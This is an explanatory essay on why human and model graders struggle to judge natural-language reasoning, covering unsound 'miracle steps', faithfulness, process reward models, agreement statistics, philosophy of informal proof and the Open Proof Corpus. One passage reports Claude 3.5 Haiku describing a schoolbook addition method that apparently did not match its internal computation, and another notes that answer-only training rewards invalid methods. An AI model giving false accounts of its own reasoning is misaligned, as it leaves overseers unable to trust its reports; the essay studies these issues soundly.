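# Why human and automated graders struggle to judge whether natural-language reasoning is correct

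## Correct answers, correct reasoning and the problem of grading

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out a series of steps in ordinary language before giving an answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A person or a program can often check the answer easily by comparing it with a known one. Checking the steps takes judgement, because the grader must work out what each sentence claims, whether it follows from what came before, and whether the steps together support the conclusion. Humans and, increasingly, other language models do this grading, but how well either does it is disputed.

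A mistake from school arithmetic shows why graders need to check the steps. A pupil simplifying 16/64 crosses out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong, because the same crossing-out turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Ekhad (2017), in *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations*, calls this getting the right answer by the wrong method. Apart from trivial cases such as 10/20, the trick works for exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators, which Weisstein, in *Anomalous Cancellation*, lists as 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A teacher who marked only the answers to those four would give full marks and not notice the mistake.

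Language models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers. They collected cases of such reasoning and sorted the faults into six types. They use the cancelled sixes to illustrate one type, numerical coincidence, of which they counted 22 instances. The most common type, with 34 instances, was performing an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero.

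### Answer, justification and cause

A model's output can be judged on three separate properties. Answer correctness is whether the final answer matches the right one, whatever came before it. Reasoning correctness is whether the written steps justify the conclusion under some stated standard. Faithfulness is whether the written steps report what actually produced the answer. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Lee and Hockenmaier's (2025) survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, points out that many authors use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which is much closer to reasoning correctness.

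Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and examined the computation inside it. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That reply correctly justifies 95, but it appears to be a false account of what happened inside the model. The result calls for some caution because the model gave its explanation after the answer, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

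The pupil with the fraction is the reverse case. If he shows his crossing-out, his working is a faithful account of an invalid method.

A grader who has only the text can therefore hope to determine whether the steps justify the answer, but not whether they produced it. That requires evidence from outside the text, such as an analysis of the model's internal computation or an experiment that changes the steps and observes the effect.

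Estimates of how often correct answers come with wrong reasoning vary widely. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had expert graders read more than 5,000 mathematical proofs written by six models. On problems from a benchmark that normally checks only final answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when a correct proof was also required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. Mang and colleagues found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25, but these are not rates for ordinary use, because they chose the 32 questions for being ones their small model never answered correctly with sound reasoning. At the high end, *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of correct answers from three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It counts a trace as flawed if it falls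 below 0.8 on the paper's own score, and a different cut-off would give a different share.

Some of this spread comes from the models and the problems, but some probably comes from the graders, because each group applied its own idea of a flaw.

### A proof is not the same object as a trace

A grader may be given a finished proof or a long record of exploration. Everything in a proof is there to convince the reader of the conclusion, so a false line is a fault unless the argument works without it. An exploratory trace contains guesses, dead ends, corrections and restarts, so a false line may be one that the model later retracted.

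One solution that Mang and colleagues print in full lies between the two. The problem is to find every pair of functions *f* and *g* on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model first rejected *f(n) = n* with *g(n) = n* after getting 2 = 1, then rejected *f(n) = n + 1* with *g(n) = n* after getting 4 = 2. Next it wrote down the correct answer, *f(n) = n* and *g(n) = 1*, without deriving it, and checked it only for *n* = 1. While trying to show that no other pair works, it made a calculation error and arrived at *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1, which is false for every *n* above 1. If that line were correct, it would rule out the answer that the model then declared the only solution.

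A grader who treats this as a proof will quickly fail it, because the problem asks for all solutions and the text never excludes the others. It is much harder to mark step by step as a trace. The two abandoned attempts are sound, since each correctly rules out a candidate. The sudden guess is not obviously an error either, because mathematicians often guess, and a guess followed by a full check is respectable. The fault could lie in the guess, in the feeble check, or only in the word "therefore" at the end. Mang and colleagues count the unexplained jump as a fault, which they call a "miracle step", but another careful grader might place the fault a few lines later.

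These problems get worse as the reasoning gets longer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), a study of what intermediate text contributes to a model's performance, notes that the traces of large reasoning models "meander for dozens of pages" in ambiguous language. It is also hard to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lee and Hockenmaier describe rules that split a trace at every sentence or blank line, as well as methods that use a language model to split it, and they warn that the resulting steps can be inconsistent in size. A grader's verdict on a step therefore depends on how the trace was split. For these reasons, a good record on finished proofs is weak evidence that the same grader could mark long traces.

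### The graders and their tools

Human graders differ mainly in what they know. An expert could solve the problem, or at least follow a solution without help. For example, the 13 judges of the Open Proof Corpus had either competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it. A paid annotator grades many items using written instructions and may lack training in the subject. Most people who read a chatbot's reasoning are lay readers, with no special knowledge or instructions. Even experts cannot judge every solution, and the annotators of Mang and colleagues set aside four problems because the material was beyond them or they were unsure that they had understood the solution.

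Automated graders come in two main kinds. A process reward model is a language model trained on examples of scored steps, with a small added component that outputs a score for each step. A model judge is a general language model that is given a solution and prompted to evaluate it. It may be prompted to decide whether the whole solution is correct, find the first error, or decide whether one particular step is sound.

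Process reward models learn from step labels, which mark single steps as right or wrong. People can supply these labels by reading the steps. A cheaper method scores each step by how likely the model is to reach the correct final answer from there. Lee and Hockenmaier treat the human labels as a measure of validity and the scores as a measure of utility. A step can have high utility without being valid. When the pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, the crossing-out is invalid, but it would get a high score because he is then certain to write the correct answer.

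Human and automated graders may also have a reference solution (a known correct solution to compare against) or a marking scheme (written rules for how many points to give for each part or deduct for each fault). The judges of the Open Proof Corpus had official solutions where these existed, and guidelines on how large an omission a correct proof could contain. Partway through the project, they also began to receive a model's summary of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict, so "human" grading is not always free of models. Dekoninck and colleagues checked whether the summaries had biased the judges towards the model's own verdicts and found no significant change.

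### Measuring a grader

Researchers score a grader by comparing its verdicts with labels they treat as correct, called the ground truth. In this field, those labels are usually verdicts from other graders whom the researchers trust more.

A false alarm is a sound solution or step that the grader marks as wrong. A missed error is a faulty solution or step that the grader passes. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders agree, or on which a grader matches the ground truth. Cohen's kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), corrects raw agreement for chance. Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes an item. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, and recall, the share of faulty items that the grader flags.

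Suppose that 100 solutions include 20 faulty ones. One grader flags 15 solutions, 12 of them rightly. Another passes everything unread.

| | Flags 15, 12 rightly | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 80 sound) | 3 | 0 |
| Missed errors (of 20 faulty) | 8 | 20 |
| Raw agreement with the labels | 89% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0 |

A grader who reads nothing can still get an almost respectable raw agreement score, so the agreement percentage means little unless we know how many items were faulty.

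When two judges of the Open Proof Corpus graded the same proof, they agreed in 90.4% of cases. About 43% of all the proofs in the corpus were correct. If the doubly graded ones had the same mix, chance alone would give about 51% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be high, at about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues solve 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*² for the error rate *p* and estimate that a single judge errs on 5% of proofs. The formula assumes that the judges err independently. If some flaws in the proofs are so well hidden that both judges tend to miss them, the judges will agree on the wrong verdict and the true error rate will be higher than 5%.

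### The claim under examination

In the related-work section of *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues briefly raise three objections to earlier attempts to evaluate large models' traces on mathematical problems. The first is that there is "no established ground truth semantics" for what correct reasoning looks like in natural language. The second is that manual evaluations are messy and typically require the researcher to read some intent into the model's text. The third is that automated evaluations are noisy and rely on other language models, themselves unverified, to pick out possible errors.

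They offer this, without testing it, as a reason for their own approach, which was to train small models on mazes where a program can check every step. They also conflate faithfulness with reasoning correctness. The research they criticise is labelled faithfulness research, but the lack of a definition of a correct step is primarily a problem for reasoning correctness.

Each of the three claims can be tested in its own way. The claim about semantics is partly theoretical, because there are competing definitions of a correct step, and partly empirical. If competent people using the same written standard reach the same verdicts, the standard works in practice even if nobody can state it as a formal definition. Testing the claim about intent requires experiments in which the experimenter knows what role a step really played and can compare that with what readers say about it. Testing the claim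 about unverified models requires measuring their error rates. That claim is also the one that could most easily become outdated, because a judge is no longer unverified once somebody has measured it on the right kind of material.

They are not fully independent, though. Measuring a model judge requires labels, which mostly come from people. If those people have no common standard, a high score for the judge shows only that it grades the way one group of people does.

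### What depends on the grades

Researchers use grades of reasoning to compare models, and final answers alone would hide differences like o3's loss of almost 30% against Gemini's 8%. Developers use the grades to choose the best of several attempts at a problem, to steer a search through possible next steps, and as a reward in training. Training on the answer alone rewards invalid methods that reach it, such as crossing out the sixes, while rewarding the steps can also reinforce any mistakes the grader approves.

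People also rely on grading to decide whether to believe a new result, for which no answer key can exist. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to establish whether research-level proofs are correct without expert review. In October of that year, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Someone has to check the rest by reading the prose. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. The cause was a sign error in one that also affected two related papers, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about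 OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more.

ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports what happened when its author, a mathematician, tried both a human and an automated grader. A senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. ChatGPT's output described one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". Neither response establishes whether the mathematics is right, because the colleague was judging whether he could follow the text and ChatGPT's error rate on this kind of work is unknown.

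Even a Lean version of a proof may leave the written argument unchecked. In September, OpenAI released one with its proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the code with the paper and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.

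## Theory: what makes an informal argument correct

A computer can check a proof written in Lean because Lean is a formal system, with a fixed language and a fixed list of rules for getting from one line to the next. For each step, the program checks whether a rule yields the new line from earlier lines or from the axioms, which are the system's starting statements. This check doesn't depend on what the symbols mean.

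The mathematician Saunders Mac Lane held in 1935 that all the steps of a proof reduce to combinations of just two operations (quoted in Hamami, 2019, *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*). One is to infer *q* from *p* and "if *p* then *q*". The other is to substitute a particular value or expression for a variable in a known theorem.

The algebra step "*x*² = 4, so *x* = 2" is correct if *x* is the side length of a square with area 4. The same words are wrong if the task is to find all real numbers whose square is 4, because −2 is also a solution. In a formal system the two arguments would look different, because the writer would have to either include the premise *x* > 0 or leave it out. With the premise, *x* + 2 is not zero, so (*x* − 2)(*x* + 2) = 0 implies *x* − 2 = 0. Without the premise, *x* = 2 does not follow.

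### What ordinary language leaves open

A grader who reads the sentence in English has to settle several things that a formal system would have forced the writer to settle, including the meaning of "so". It could mean that *x* must be 2, or only that 2 is one value that works, which would be a good answer if someone had asked for an example. In *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, Taylor shows how to translate formal rules into ordinary prose and back, but warns that the translation cannot be precise.

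Another is the missing premise. In the square problem, hardly anyone would write that *x* is positive, because everyone knows that lengths are positive.

Ordinary language also has no fixed step size. The textbook proof that √2 is irrational moves from "*a*² is even" to "*a* is even" without comment. Hamami points out that a first-year student may need to prove this, while a mathematician sees a single step. Annotators disagree even about whether trivial statements are necessary. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a collection of science explanations containing the line "A part of something is present in that something", which one research team marked as a necessary step and another marked as unnecessary.

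Finally, nobody has a complete list of the rules. Larvor, in *How to think about informal proofs*, objects to formal accounts of proof because mathematicians' inferences often depend on the subject. His example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses the fact that no number greater than 1 divides both *n* and *n* + 1. Logic alone does not supply this fact about whole numbers. Hamami replies that mathematicians have many rules of limited scope. This seems right, but it means that the list grows with every new theorem.

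### Correct because it could be formalised

The best-known account of informal proof treats formal proof as the ideal but allows the written text to fall short of it. Mac Lane wrote in 1986 that a proof in practice is "a sketch, in sufficient detail to make possible a routine translation" into a formal proof. Hamami calls this the standard view and says it is almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians. On this view, our step about the square is correct because it sketches the short derivation above.

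A common objection is that translating a proof into a formal language is often very hard, not routine. Hamami answers that "routine" here means mechanical, so an algorithm could do the translation, though it can still be enormously long. This defends the definition but makes it less useful to a grader, who cannot test a proof with a translation that nobody could finish by hand.

Hamami therefore adds an account of how mathematicians judge proofs without formalising them. The reader breaks an inference into smaller ones until she can judge each without breaking it down further, then checks each against the rules she learned in her training. The proof is rigorous if a typical member of the field could do this for every inference in it. The reader's methods for filling a gap must be common knowledge in the field and work in a reasonable time, so a proof that relies on an unstated lemma that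 would take days to prove is not rigorous.

A grader could follow this procedure, and it is close to what a careful referee does. But it starts after the premises have been identified, and in our example identifying them is the grader's whole problem. The rule "*X*² = 4, so *X* = 2" works for lengths but not for real numbers in general. Hamami notes that writers sometimes leave premises implicit and that identifying them is essential to checking an inference, but he assumes for the rest of the paper that the reader has already identified them.

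Hamami also describes a game that comes closer to solving this problem. A challenger may question any premise or inference in a proof, and the defender must answer using only what she knew before she declared the proof rigorous. If the challenger asks how she knows that *x* is not −2, she could say that *x* is a length, or she could have no answer. The game works if the defender is honest about what she knew. It is harder to play with a language model, which may produce a new justification when asked. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method for a sum that it had apparently done another way.

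The philosopher Jody Azzouni defends a looser connection between informal and formal proofs. On his derivation-indicator view, an ordinary proof convinces other mathematicians that some formal derivation exists, but it is not an abbreviation of that derivation. This is supposed to explain why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are correct. Carl and Koepke's *Interpreting Naproche* presents software, built on a similar idea, that automatically turns simple proofs in ordinary language into derivations. Their project treats the corresponding derivation as the meaning of the text. Valmeekam and colleagues complain that mathematics has no established semantics for correct reasoning in natural language. The Naproche approach offers at least a candidate, but a program that handles simple texts does not establish it for the sprawling traces they had in mind.

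The main difficulty for Azzouni's view is that an informal argument can match too many formal ones. Tanswell (2015), in *A problem with the dependence of informal proofs on formal proofs*, calls this overgeneration. In a passage that Hamami quotes, Tanswell asks what would stop an informal proof from corresponding to both a correct formal proof and an incorrect one. Our example matches a correct derivation if the translator writes down *x* > 0 and a faulty one otherwise.

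Hamami replies that the routine translation itself selects the right formal proofs, because it always yields a correct one when applied to an informal proof that someone has correctly judged rigorous. That may answer Tanswell's question about what rigour is, but it cannot help a grader, because the grader does not yet know whether the proof is rigorous.

Other critics think the standard view is wrong about what makes a proof correct. Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, argues that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs, not formal derivations, and disputes that every ordinary proof can be formalised in a first-order system, the usual kind of formal logic. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, accept that good informal proofs can generally be formalised, but say this is because logicians designed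 formal systems to capture arguments mathematicians already accepted. If they are right, a formal checker's authority comes from human judgement. That is a serious point about the foundations, but neither paper gives graders a way to test a doubtful step. Rav does describe a puzzled reader picking up pencil and paper and looking for a path from *A* to *B*. This is very close to Hamami's procedure, so the two sides disagree more about why this way of reading a proof works than about how to do it.

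### Correct because mathematicians come to accept it

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) calls a proof a message. Its author tries it out on colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal, where referees read it. If the result attracts interest, other people restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own work. Confidence in the result grows with each step, and the paper argues that mathematicians' errors "are corrected, not by formal symbolic logic, but by other mathematicians".

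This procedure does find errors, but it can be very slow. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Most results never get this much attention. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and they say that most were ignored.

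The process is also better at judging theorems than steps. De Millo and colleagues describe how an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's proof, but neither did. A third group then produced a new proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. The evidence now favoured the American theorem, although nobody had located the faulty step. This outcome would not help a grader who has to judge whether a particular step in a trace is sound.

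### Steps that are only probable

Everything so far assumes that a correct step is one whose conclusion must be true if its premises are. Most reasoning outside mathematics does not meet that standard and should not have to. Suppose a doctor writes, "She has a sore throat and a fever, and the swab found streptococcus, so streptococcus is making her ill." This step is reasonable but not deductively valid, because some people carry the bacterium without harm, and a virus could be causing her symptoms.

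Logicians call such reasoning defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even if all the original premises remain true. It might support a different conclusion, as a positive test for glandular fever would, or it might only remove the support for the old one, as news that the laboratory had mixed up its samples would. By contrast, adding premises never makes a deductively valid argument invalid.

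Adding a premise can make an informal argument meet the deductive standard, but that doesn't settle whether the argument is correct. "He signed the contract, so he owes the money" becomes valid with the premise "Everyone who signs a contract owes what it says", but that premise is false, since a signer might be fourteen or have a gun to his head. The weaker premise "Everyone who signs owes the money unless there is an exception" is true, but the grader then needs to know whether there is an exception, and may not be able to tell from the text.

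A grader can better judge such a step by asking how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the writer overlooked a reason to doubt it. The answers depend on how the conclusion will be used, since evidence good enough to win a civil claim may be far too weak for a criminal conviction. They also depend on what the writer could have known. If the patient turns out to have had only a virus, the doctor's conclusion was false, but the reasoning may still have been good. A grader with an answer key will be tempted to mark the reasoning down anyway.

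### Unstated premises and charitable reading

An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise. Leaving premises out is normal and usually helpful. Hamami cites the philosopher Don Fallis, who explains that mathematicians leave gaps because full detail would make their proofs harder to follow, and because they expect readers to fill the gaps from shared background knowledge.

Logic does not determine which missing premise the reader should supply. In our example, the weakest premise that would make the step valid is that *x* is not −2, but the writer probably did not have that in mind. "*x* is positive" or "*x* is a length" would also work. In fact, any argument becomes valid if the reader adds "if these premises are true, then so is the conclusion", so a grader who allows that addition will never find an invalid step.

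The usual remedy is to read charitably within limits. A charitable reading interprets an argument as its strongest plausible version, so any premise the reader supplies must fit the context and be something the writer could reasonably have relied on. The premise *x* > 0 is given in the problem about the square, but it would be false in the problem about all real numbers, so the step there fails even on a charitable reading.

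Harder cases lie in between. Suppose a trace about a thrown ball contains the line "*t*² = 4, so *t* = 2", where *t* is the time in seconds at which the ball passes a mark. If the clock started at the throw, *t* cannot be negative, so the step is correct. If it started when the ball was at its highest point, *t* could also be −2, because the ball may have passed the same mark two seconds before that, on the way up. If the problem does not say when the clock started, two careful graders could label the step differently without either making a mistake.

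How charitable a grader should be also depends on what they are trying to find out. Someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion is true should repair the argument as well as they can. A teacher who wants to know what a pupil understands should repair less, because a pupil who has never heard of negative roots writes the same line as one who ruled out −2 for a good reason. The same goes for a researcher who wants to know how well a model reasons.

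A thought experiment by the philosopher Mark Steiner, which Hamami discusses, shows how a grader can wrongly reject a proof or wrongly accept one. Steiner proposes that a mathematician knows a proof if she could turn it into a formal one with the help of a logician who adds no premises of his own. A dull logician will fail through no fault of hers, and a superhuman one will find a complete proof even if she never had one. Steiner therefore wants a logician who is brilliant at manipulating symbols but has no mathematical creativity. Few human experts fit this description, and a language model that can solve the problem itself may not fit it either. A grader who can solve the problem might fill a gap in the proof so easily that they don't notice it.

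### Four working definitions

Researchers who build automated graders have to label their data before philosophers agree on what makes an argument correct. Lee and Hockenmaier survey many criteria, four of which could each define a good step: it is true in itself, follows from the earlier steps, is relevant to the task, or raises the chance of reaching the right answer. They call the first groundedness (truth according to the question and any accompanying documents), the second validity, and the fourth utility. They treat relevance as part of informativeness, which they consider close to utility.

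These definitions can disagree about a single step. Suppose the question is "A square has side *x* and area 4. What is *x*⁴?" A model writes "*x*² = 4" as its first step, "so *x* = 2" as its second, and then gives the correct answer, 16. The second step gets these labels:

| Definition | Label for "so *x* = 2" | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| True in itself | Right | The side of the square is 2 |
| Follows from the earlier steps | Wrong | The only earlier step, *x*² = 4, also allows −2 |
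| Relevant to the task | Right | The question is about a power of *x* |
| Raises the chance of the right answer | Wrong | Squaring both sides of *x*² = 4 already gives 16, so the step adds nothing |

Even these labels depend on how each criterion is defined. Lee and Hockenmaier report that some researchers count a step as valid only if the earlier steps entail it, while others require only that it does not contradict them. The step would pass the weaker test, since *x* = 2 does not contradict *x*² = 4. It would also pass the stricter test if the grader took "*x* is a side" from the question, because a length cannot be negative. The step would score highly on utility if the label measured only the chance of reaching the right answer from there, and not whether the step raised that chance.

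Lee and Hockenmaier also distinguish validity from coherence, which is whether the earlier steps supply what a step uses. If a trace says "Next, we add 42 to 16" and no earlier step introduced the 42, the step is incoherent, but it may still be valid if the 42 could have been worked out from the question. This is the problem of step size again, and they describe coherence as inherently more subjective than the other criteria.

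Each definition suits some purpose. Someone checking a summary against its sources cares most about truth, and someone searching for a solution may care only about utility. Reasoning correctness depends mainly on validity. Mixing up the definitions can make a grader look worse than it is. If a grader is trained on utility labels and tested on validity labels, its score will partly reflect the difference between the two definitions.

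### What a stated standard can settle

Some informal arguments are clearly wrong, even though the border between correct and incorrect arguments is vague. For example, "*x*² = 4, so *x* = 5" is wrong for any real number *x*, and no plausible unstated premise would fix it. If most of the errors in a set of solutions are this clear, graders can do well without a definition of correctness.

For less clear-cut cases, researchers can write down a standard. They might tell graders to treat variables as real numbers unless the task restricts them, to accept an unstated premise only if the task supplies it, and to fail a "find all" answer that misses a solution. These instructions settle both versions of our example. Two graders could follow them and agree on the labels even if one sided with Mac Lane and the other with Rav. The Open Proof Corpus gave its judges guidelines of this sort on omissions.

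Shared training can also help people agree on whether an argument is valid. In *Rigour and Proof*, Tatton-Brown (2020) tries to explain validity in terms of how people learn to read and write valid proofs, and he uses this account to explain why mathematicians are so good at resolving disputes about validity. People can share a skill without being able to state its rules, as native speakers do when they notice that a sentence is ungrammatical.

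This seems to me the strongest reply to the sceptics, but it has limits.

Graders can agree and still be wrong. If a study told them to fail every step with an unstated premise, they might agree almost perfectly while failing nearly every published proof. Mathematicians also learn to judge proofs mostly from proofs by people who could fill the gaps they left. A language model may leave the same gap without being able to fill it, and a grader cannot tell the difference from the text alone.

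## Agreement studies: how far human graders agree with one another

Mathematicians have a reputation for agreeing about which proofs are correct, and Azzouni and Tatton-Brown both try to explain why. Researchers in mathematics education have tested that reputation by giving several mathematicians the same short arguments and comparing their verdicts.

### Mathematicians judging short arguments

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) interviewed eight research mathematicians at a regional university in the United States. He gave them up to eight arguments about number theory, in which none of them specialized. He said that four came from students in an introductory proof course and that the other four were of the kind a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. The mathematicians thought aloud while they decided whether each argument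 was valid. Most ran out of time, so only two or three read each of the last two arguments.

All eight rejected three of the arguments. One of these relied on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This is false for 21, whose prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Another was meant to prove that if *n*² is divisible by 3 then so is *n*, but it started from the assumption that *n* is divisible by 3.

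The mathematicians disagreed about a different five-line argument for the same statement. It starts from *n*² = 3*x* for some integer *x*, rewrites this as *n* · *n* = 3*x*, and ends with the claim that 3 divides *n*. The claim is true, but the argument omits the theorem needed to justify it, which is that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. Five mathematicians judged the argument invalid, two judged it valid, and one said it depended on what the student already knew.

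All eight mathematicians noticed the gap and knew which theorem would fill it, but they didn't know whether a student on this course could take that theorem for granted. One reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class had already proved the theorem, so the student should have justified the step. The mathematician who said "it depends" would have accepted the same five lines if the interviewer had written them.

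Six of the eight said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Four said they were more inclined to assume a dubious step was wrong if a student had written it, and one of them added that he would never finish grading if he gave students the benefit of the doubt he gave colleagues. A language model may write like a colleague but make the mistakes of a student, so it is unclear which approach graders should take with its proofs.

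Weber also recorded how the mathematicians checked single steps. On 225 occasions, one of them read an assertion that needed checking. They accepted it at once on 122 of these, rejected it on 20 and could not decide on 6. On the other 77, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept it. In 19 of those 77 cases, they only looked at examples. One mathematician accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even *a*, after checking that 3² + 1 = 10. The claim is true, but one example does not prove it. Weber suggests that the mathematicians may have wanted high confidence rather than certainty. If so, two graders could easily agree about a plausible step that neither has really checked.

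Later studies found more disagreement. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students as they checked proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on the surface features of the arguments. The mathematicians paid more attention to the logic, but they still sometimes appeared to disagree about whether even short proofs were valid.

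Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians to judge a single argument in undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. The researchers showed those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds.

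If those who accepted the argument had simply missed a flaw, many should have changed their verdict when they saw the objection. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Their result is good evidence that standards can differ, but a study of one argument cannot show how often the difference matters.

### Is disagreement confined to unusual proofs?

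Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. According to the summary by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), two were typical textbook proofs, one consisted only of a picture, one relied on a computer, and one offered only empirical evidence. The computer-assisted argument was accepted by 62% of the mathematicians and the picture by 39%. More than 98% agreed on the other three, accepting the textbook proofs and rejecting the empirical argument. The mathematicians considered the picture and the computer-assisted argument atypical, and knew that many colleagues might disagree with their verdicts.

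To compare these results with studies that use two graders, we can calculate how often two mathematicians chosen at random would give the same verdict. If 62% of mathematicians accept an argument, a random pair will agree about it 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). For the picture the figure is 52%, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. For an argument on which 98% agree, it is 96%.

The gap in the student's argument about *n*² divided mathematicians just as much. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven who gave Weber a definite verdict, only 11 agree, which is again 52%. Yet the argument's method was ordinary, and the calculus argument also came from ordinary undergraduate material. So missing steps can cause disagreement, as pictures and computers can. Textbook proofs probably avoid this problem because their authors have already adjusted the amount of detail to suit their readers,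 which nobody has done for a proof that a model has just written.

### How the Open Proof Corpus was graded

The Open Proof Corpus is a much larger test on model-written proofs. Its 13 judges marked 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect over four weeks. The proofs covered 1,010 competition problems, about 84% at high-school level and the rest at undergraduate level.

Dekoninck and colleagues began with a pilot in which four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs. Around 35% of these went to two judges. The researchers encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities and used their questions to improve the instructions.

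The final guidelines tell judges to pass a proof if it would earn at least 5 out of 7 points in a full grading. A proof might lose one point for a small calculation error, an easy-to-fix edge case, or a skipped step that takes little thought. It fails if it calls a step trivial when the step is not immediately obvious, leaves out heavy algebra, generalises from a pattern without proof, or cites a theorem the judge cannot quickly find online. The prompt had told the models not to skip steps, so the guidelines add that a judge should assume a model cannot derive a step it calls trivial.

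That last rule settles how much benefit of the doubt to give the author, a question that had troubled Weber's mathematicians. Judges can still disagree under the guidelines. When grading the five lines about *n*², one judge might deduct a point for skipping a short step, while another might fail the proof because the skipped step is the only hard part.

Two judges graded about 10% of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs, with a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements as they arose. Most happened because a judge overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have helped.

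This level of agreement is impressive for such hard material, but it probably overstates how well two mathematicians would agree if they worked separately. The judges could discuss ambiguities in a shared channel, and the coordinator spoke to anyone whose verdicts often differed from the others'. Judges could also abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

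After the first several hundred proofs, the judges saw lists of up to four possible faults, generated by OpenAI's o4-mini. The judges reported that the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the lists biased them, Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini judge proofs too and compared how often the human judges agreed with it before and after the lists were introduced.

The lack of a significant change makes a large bias towards o4-mini's verdicts unlikely, but the check could have missed a small one. The mix of problems and models also changed during the project, which might have hidden a shift. The check also does not test whether two judges who see the same list make the same mistakes. If the list includes four harmless details and omits the real fault, it could distract both judges from that fault. They would then agree with each other, and the rate of agreement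 with o4-mini might hardly change.

### What 90.4% agreement implies about errors

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs on 5% of proofs, but this estimate depends on the judges erring independently. In their equation, 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², the first term is the chance that both judges are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. With *p* at 5.06%, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.26%.

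We can also do the calculation without assuming independence. Whenever two judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The average error rate is therefore half the disagreement rate, plus the share of proofs that both judges get wrong. Call that share *b*. Then

average error rate = 9.6% / 2 + *b* = 4.8% + *b*.

We can't estimate *b* by comparing the two judges' verdicts, because the verdicts match whether both judges are right or both make the same mistake. The average error rate must be at least 4.8%, but the agreement rate sets no upper limit on it. Given the margin of error in the agreement rate, the lower limit could be anywhere from 3.5% to 6.1%.

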